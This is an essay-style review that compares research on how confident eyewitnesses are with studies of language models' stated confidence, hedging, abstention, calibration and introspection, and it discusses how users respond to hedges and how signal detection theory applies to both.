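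Listeners can also ignore differences in confidence. In three studies by Lebensfeld and Laura Smalarz, people read about witnesses who had seen a crime under poor conditions, such as bad light or long distance. They believed highly confident witnesses about as often as moderately confident ones. Jury instructions about the reliability of confident witnesses didn't remove the effect, and expert testimony only weakened it. Yet when Wixted and Mickes examined data from people who had seen a culprit from 10 to 210 feet away, the highly confident ones remained accurate at all but the greatest distance. Some skepticism is reasonable, since real conditions can be worse than those in experiments, but a juror who ignores the difference between "certain" and "fairly sure" loses useful information.

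Lebensfeld suspected that readers saw the confident witnesses as poorly calibrated. Her own experiment did not support that explanation, though her attempt to change readers' views of calibration may have failed. The idea came from research by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, who had people read testimony about a break-in. Readers found a confident witness more credible than an unsure one when the testimony contained no mistake, but less credible when it contained a mistake about the time. People can therefore appreciate a well-placed hedge, but only if they learn what the witness got wrong.

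### What users think a model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem with chatbots. They showed 301 people answers from three language models, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The participants did not see the models' internal probabilities, and most knew little about the topics. The researchers measured the models' confidence with the same kinds of probabilities that Kadavath and colleagues had used.

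The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.75 to 0.78. Users' judgments, based on the models' ordinary explanations, scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance, so the wording conveyed little of that confidence. Users also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers changed the wording and length of the explanations. Some began "I am sure", others "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. Users trusted the answers less as the wording became less certain. They also trusted answers with long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, more than those with short ones of 24 to 34 words, and trusted answers with no explanation least. The longer explanations didn't help users judge whether an answer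 was correct. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

Length therefore raises confidence whether or not the answer is right, somewhat as praise does after an identification. A developer who wants users to notice a hedge should be careful about following it with a long, fluent explanation.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, for instance "I am not sure" with a low probability. In this subset, users' judgments were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations. This selection simulated a model that always hedges appropriately, but the researchers did not test such a model. They had also chosen questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so hedges could be more informative than they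 would be on mostly easy questions.

Matching the wording did not improve people's own answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. Users can learn from a hedge that an answer is doubtful, but they also need a way to find a better one. These users were supposed to rely on their own knowledge and the model's response.

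### How users respond to doubt and abstention

Hedges can also make people trust a system less without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept a system's answers, but no more accurate. Users adopted a stricter criterion without improving their discriminability, much as witnesses do when warned not to guess.

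More detailed signals have not reliably solved the problem. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing users where a model was uncertain. Marks on individual words made people agree with the model more, without helping them detect its errors. Marks on relations, a coarser unit, led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking. The problem may be worse in long answers, where users must also work out which of several doubts matter for their task (*U-Lens*, 2026).

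Users like complete abstention even less. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 Americans rated a system's responses to 18 questions about subjects such as health and law. Half of the answers it gave were deliberately false. Depending on the group, the system abstained zero, two or four times, with or without an explanation.

People rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones, but were still more satisfied with the false answers than with "I am unable to answer that question". Explaining an abstention, for example by citing a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when the system abstained twice. When it abstained four times, the improvement was too small to rule out chance. These participants had no stake in the answers, and someone who had acted on false medical advice might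 rate it differently.

People also rated the system's answers as equally accurate whether or not it sometimes abstained. The researchers had assigned the abstentions by rotation, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group, and users were right not to rate the abstaining system's answers higher. Nahar and colleagues infer that users did not take abstention as a sign of care, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would come to trust a model whose abstentions removed its worst answers.

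The dissatisfaction is still a problem for developers who train models on users' ratings. If people prefer an answer they suspect is false to an admission of ignorance, training on their ratings will reward guessing.

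## How far a language model resembles a witness

Witnesses and language models have mostly been studied in separate experiments with different tasks. A fair comparison requires giving people and models the same tests. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) did this in five studies, reported in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*.

### People and chatbots on the same tasks

Chatbots and people recruited online predicted football results and Oscar winners, guessed what quick sketches showed, and answered two sets of trivia questions. The researchers used ChatGPT-3.5 and early versions of Gemini for the predictions. They used ChatGPT-4 and 4o and Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 Flash for the sketches and trivia. The trivia studies also included Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5.

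In the sketch and trivia studies, participants estimated their total score before the main round and again after it. Nobody told them which of their answers in that round were right. The table shows the average gap between estimated and actual score, before and after the round:

| | Sketches (20) | General trivia (22) | Trivia about one university (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
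| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

Both people and chatbots were usually overconfident. Gemini predicted that it would identify 10 of the 20 sketches, got fewer than one right on average, and then estimated that it had got more than 14. Bittel writes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University article about the research, that "only the humans appeared able to adjust expectations", which is a stronger claim than the figures support. People's estimates clearly improved only on the sketches, and the improvement on the university trivia could be due to chance. After the general trivia, people were too pessimistic, guessing that they had done worse than a coin toss would. Claude Haiku's estimates improved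 in both of its studies, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's never did.

Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from the experience of answering, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots have no such experience. But a witness makes one identification and never has to estimate a total score, so confidence in single answers is a closer comparison. On that measure, the chatbots did about as well as people. On the sketches, the area under the ROC curve was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini. On the general trivia, it was 0.50 for people, which is no better than chance, and 0.65 for Claude Sonnet, the best of the chatbots.

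These comparisons are less certain than the sample sizes suggest, because asking one chatbot the same questions 100 times is not like testing 100 people. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* also reports that confidence tracked accuracy in both experts and models, but the experts stated their confidence, while the researchers calculated the models' confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to texts.

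Tests of newer models have again found overconfidence, though without a human comparison group. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the questions right.

One test varied only the difficulty. Models were given a person's sex and minimum age, then guessed the age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. American life tables supplied the true chance. On average, the models stated 34% for a margin of one year, when the true chance was 10%, and 81% for a margin of 20 years, when it was 92%. People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, but any confidence that follows difficulty imperfectly will produce this pattern, so it doesn't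 show that people and models judge their own answers in the same way.

On this test, the stated confidence of models trained to reason at length had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the other models. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so models from late 2026 may do better.

### Asking the same question twice

Testing a witness's memory with a lineup also changes that memory. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which witnesses viewed two lineups, with the culprit in the second. Witnesses identified him 76% of the time when all the fillers were new, but only 42% of the time when one filler had also appeared in the first lineup. In another experiment, 88% of people who picked someone at a showup picked the same person from a later lineup, whether or not their first choice was correct.

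Answering a question doesn't change a language model's weights, so a researcher can repeat a test in a new chat without the first attempt affecting the second. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain and measured their confidence. They then asked the same questions in new chats with the option added, and the earlier confidence predicted which ones a model would decline. Nobody could run this experiment on witnesses, because the first lineup would influence the second.

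The rule that only the first test counts applies to a conversation with a model, but not to the model itself. Within a conversation, even a neutral question may affect the model. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tracked internal activity associated with four states, including happiness and boredom, in eight open models. Asking a model to rate its state shifted this activity by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. Asking about the length of its last reply shifted it just as much. The researchers did not study confidence, but their results are a reason to measure it in a separate chat. A new chat can't undo overconfidence that the model acquired in training.

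### Track records and outside observers

The police seldom learn whether a witness was right. Lin and colleagues describe St. Clair Steward, whom a witness picked from mugshots and again from a lineup. He spent two months in jail before DNA evidence cleared him. Without that evidence, the two matching identifications would have looked convincing.

Developers can use a model's track record to correct its stated confidence, which a court can't do for a witness. But a track record also makes stated confidence less necessary. A court asks a witness how sure she is because nobody else has access to her memory, but someone who has studied a model's past answers may predict its errors as well as the model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that a system trained on the records of many models was better at predicting whether answers were right than models trained to judge only their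 own.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's internal activity contains information that an outside observer would lack. They trained small programs to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using its activity as it read the question. Programs given a different model's activity generally did about as well. But on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, using the model's own activity gave a small advantage, about 5%, for facts and none for mathematics. We would expect this if each model has learned a somewhat different set of facts. The main tests used only three models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

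### Agreement among copies

The outside programs did well partly because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If each had been right 60% of the time and their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on 52% of questions. Some of the overlap occurs because some questions are harder than others, but it still makes one model a poor check on another.

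Suppose a source is right 70% of the time on questions with two options. When three independent sources like this agree, they are right about 93% of the time. If the second and third only repeat the first, they are right 70% of the time. When repeated answers from one model agree, their accuracy falls somewhere in between, because the model will also repeat any error it has learned.

Witnesses are not always independent either. Both victims named Ronald Cotton at his second trial, although one had first picked someone else. Still, two strangers who saw the same crime have separate memories, while two copies of a model have identical weights. A person may be a better check on a model than another model. In Cash and colleagues' general trivia study, most pairs of chatbots were overconfident on the same questions, but there was almost no relationship between where chatbots were overconfident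 and where people were. In the sketch and university studies, however, people and chatbots mostly struggled with the same items.

### What "I don't know" expresses

A witness learned to say "I don't know" long before the crime, and nobody rewarded her for saying it at lineups. Developers do shape when a language model says it, so the model's use of the phrase could depend mostly on the kind of question and little on what the model knows.

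The same words can also have different causes in different models. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined questions about people by default, unless a familiar name suppressed the refusal. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports roughly the opposite in Qwen3-4B, a small open model that made confident assertions unless internal signals of uncertainty overrode them. Changing those signals affected its hedges, abstentions and numerical ratings. One model may therefore say "I don't know" because it has no internal signal of knowledge, while another may say it because a signal of uncertainty is present.

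A learned phrase can still be an accurate report if the model uses it when its confidence is low. Kumaran, Daw and their coauthors tested this by changing the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained less when they added a pattern associated with high confidence, and more when they subtracted it. But they found the pattern partly by looking at how much probability the model gave to abstaining, so it may include a tendency to abstain as well as confidence. The ratings from the round without an abstention option avoid this problem, and they predicted abstention far better than the question's topic did.

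The researchers also told the models in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. An abstention may therefore have meant "none of these" rather than "I don't know". A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the researchers left it out. The results show that abstention can depend on confidence, but not that it does in every model.

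### Whether stated confidence reports an internal state

In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) discuss how confidence may arise differently in people and language models. Psychologists usually think that people evaluate a decision separately from making it, which lets them notice an error they have just made. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models may not evaluate their answers separately unless someone prompts them to.

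A later experiment suggests that some models compute their confidence before they are asked to report it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B trivia questions and then how confident it was. The model's internal activity immediately after its answer influenced the rating, although the request for a rating came later in the text. When the researchers moved this activity from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer were unchanged.

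That activity accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while the probabilities of the words in the answer accounted for only 10%, so stated confidence reflected more than word probability. But its area under the ROC curve was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the word probabilities, so a separate evaluation is not necessarily a better one. The researchers leave open whether this process counts as introspection in a stronger sense.

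Other experiments show that surface features influence confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that inserting "Wait," or "Hmm," into a model's reasoning changed its confidence. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), stated confidence separated right from wrong answers well, with an area under the curve of 0.88. But changing the prompt's format lowered stated confidence by about 3 points, while conflicting medical information had no significant effect. Some small models hardly vary their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave nearly the highest possible rating more than 90% of the time, although their internal probabilities were informative.

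Researchers have also tested introspection more generally, by altering a model's internal activity and asking whether it notices. The visible text stays the same, so the model can't get the answer by reading it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models can report such changes accurately but do so inconsistently. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports a change and where in the text it places that change.

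Language models' reports about their own internal states are often unreliable, and a model's confidence may not show which reports are wrong. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered the activity of eight open models on some trials and made only a sham change on others. Confidence predicted a report's correctness better than chance in only two of the models, with areas under the curve of 0.65 and 0.59.

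Some of what looks like self-knowledge in language models may not require introspection. A model can predict its own behavior better than other models can, but *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of judgments about language in which similarity between models explained most of this advantage.

Models and witnesses are both sensitive to surface cues. Praise and poor lineup fillers, for example, raise a witness's confidence without improving her memory. In both cases, confidence can reflect a real internal signal and irrelevant cues at the same time. How much each contributes matters in practice, and it seems to differ between models.

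### One kind of question and every kind

Witnesses at lineups all perform the same task, so researchers can combine 15 experiments into one figure for accuracy at high confidence. A model, however, may have to recall a date, solve an equation and interpret a poem in the same conversation. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on logic puzzles and when judging whether a supplied answer was false, but mostly underconfident on science questions and reading passages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research that also finds large differences between tasks, and between ways of asking for confidence.

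No general accuracy figure for models corresponds to the statement that confident witnesses in pristine conditions are right about 95% of the time. Any such figure for a model needs to be reported with the subject, the difficulty of the questions and the method of asking. This difference is a reason not to borrow numbers from lineup research, but it doesn't rule out borrowing its methods.

### Shared theory and separate findings

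The strongest reason to think that methods from eyewitness research can apply to language models is that signal detection theory does not depend on how brains work. Any system that decides on noisy evidence, whether a witness, a model or a smoke alarm, has some discriminability and some criterion.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the theory to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models made simple two-way judgments, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative. When a prompt said that giving one of the two answers was risky, all three models shifted their criterion to make that answer less likely, much as witnesses shift theirs after a warning.

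The theory also helps correct a flaw in comparisons like Cash and colleagues'. Someone who is better at a task has more information for judging their own answers, so their confidence can seem to separate right answers from wrong ones better even if they are no better at self-assessment. Servajean and Servajean therefore measured the share of the information available for a decision that the models also used in their confidence ratings, with 1 meaning all of it. Every model scored above 0.5 on every task, and some came close to 1, but none reached it.

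This ratio requires a choice between two answers, which many questions do not offer. The early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know*, a 2026 paper on open-ended factual questions, applied the ratio without such a choice, and its method forced the result to be close to 1. The later version uses a different measure. So the theory's distinction between criterion and discriminability applies widely, but some of its formulas do not.

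The argument for treating the comparison only as a source of hypotheses is that the theory can describe the effect of a warning or a compliment but can't predict how large it will be, or even whether it will change the criterion or discriminability. That takes experiments, and their results have already differed between witnesses and models. For example, praise sways witnesses more than contradiction does, while several models gave too much weight to contradiction. As Cash and colleagues point out, similar results need not come from similar processes, so even a match on one task is weak evidence that witnesses and models will match on another.

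Both positions are sound, because one is about how to measure a decision and the other is about what the measurements will show. A finding about witnesses is a good reason to run the corresponding experiment on a model, but it can't replace that experiment. The experiment is usually much easier to run on a model, which can answer thousands of questions in fresh chats with no memory of earlier tests.
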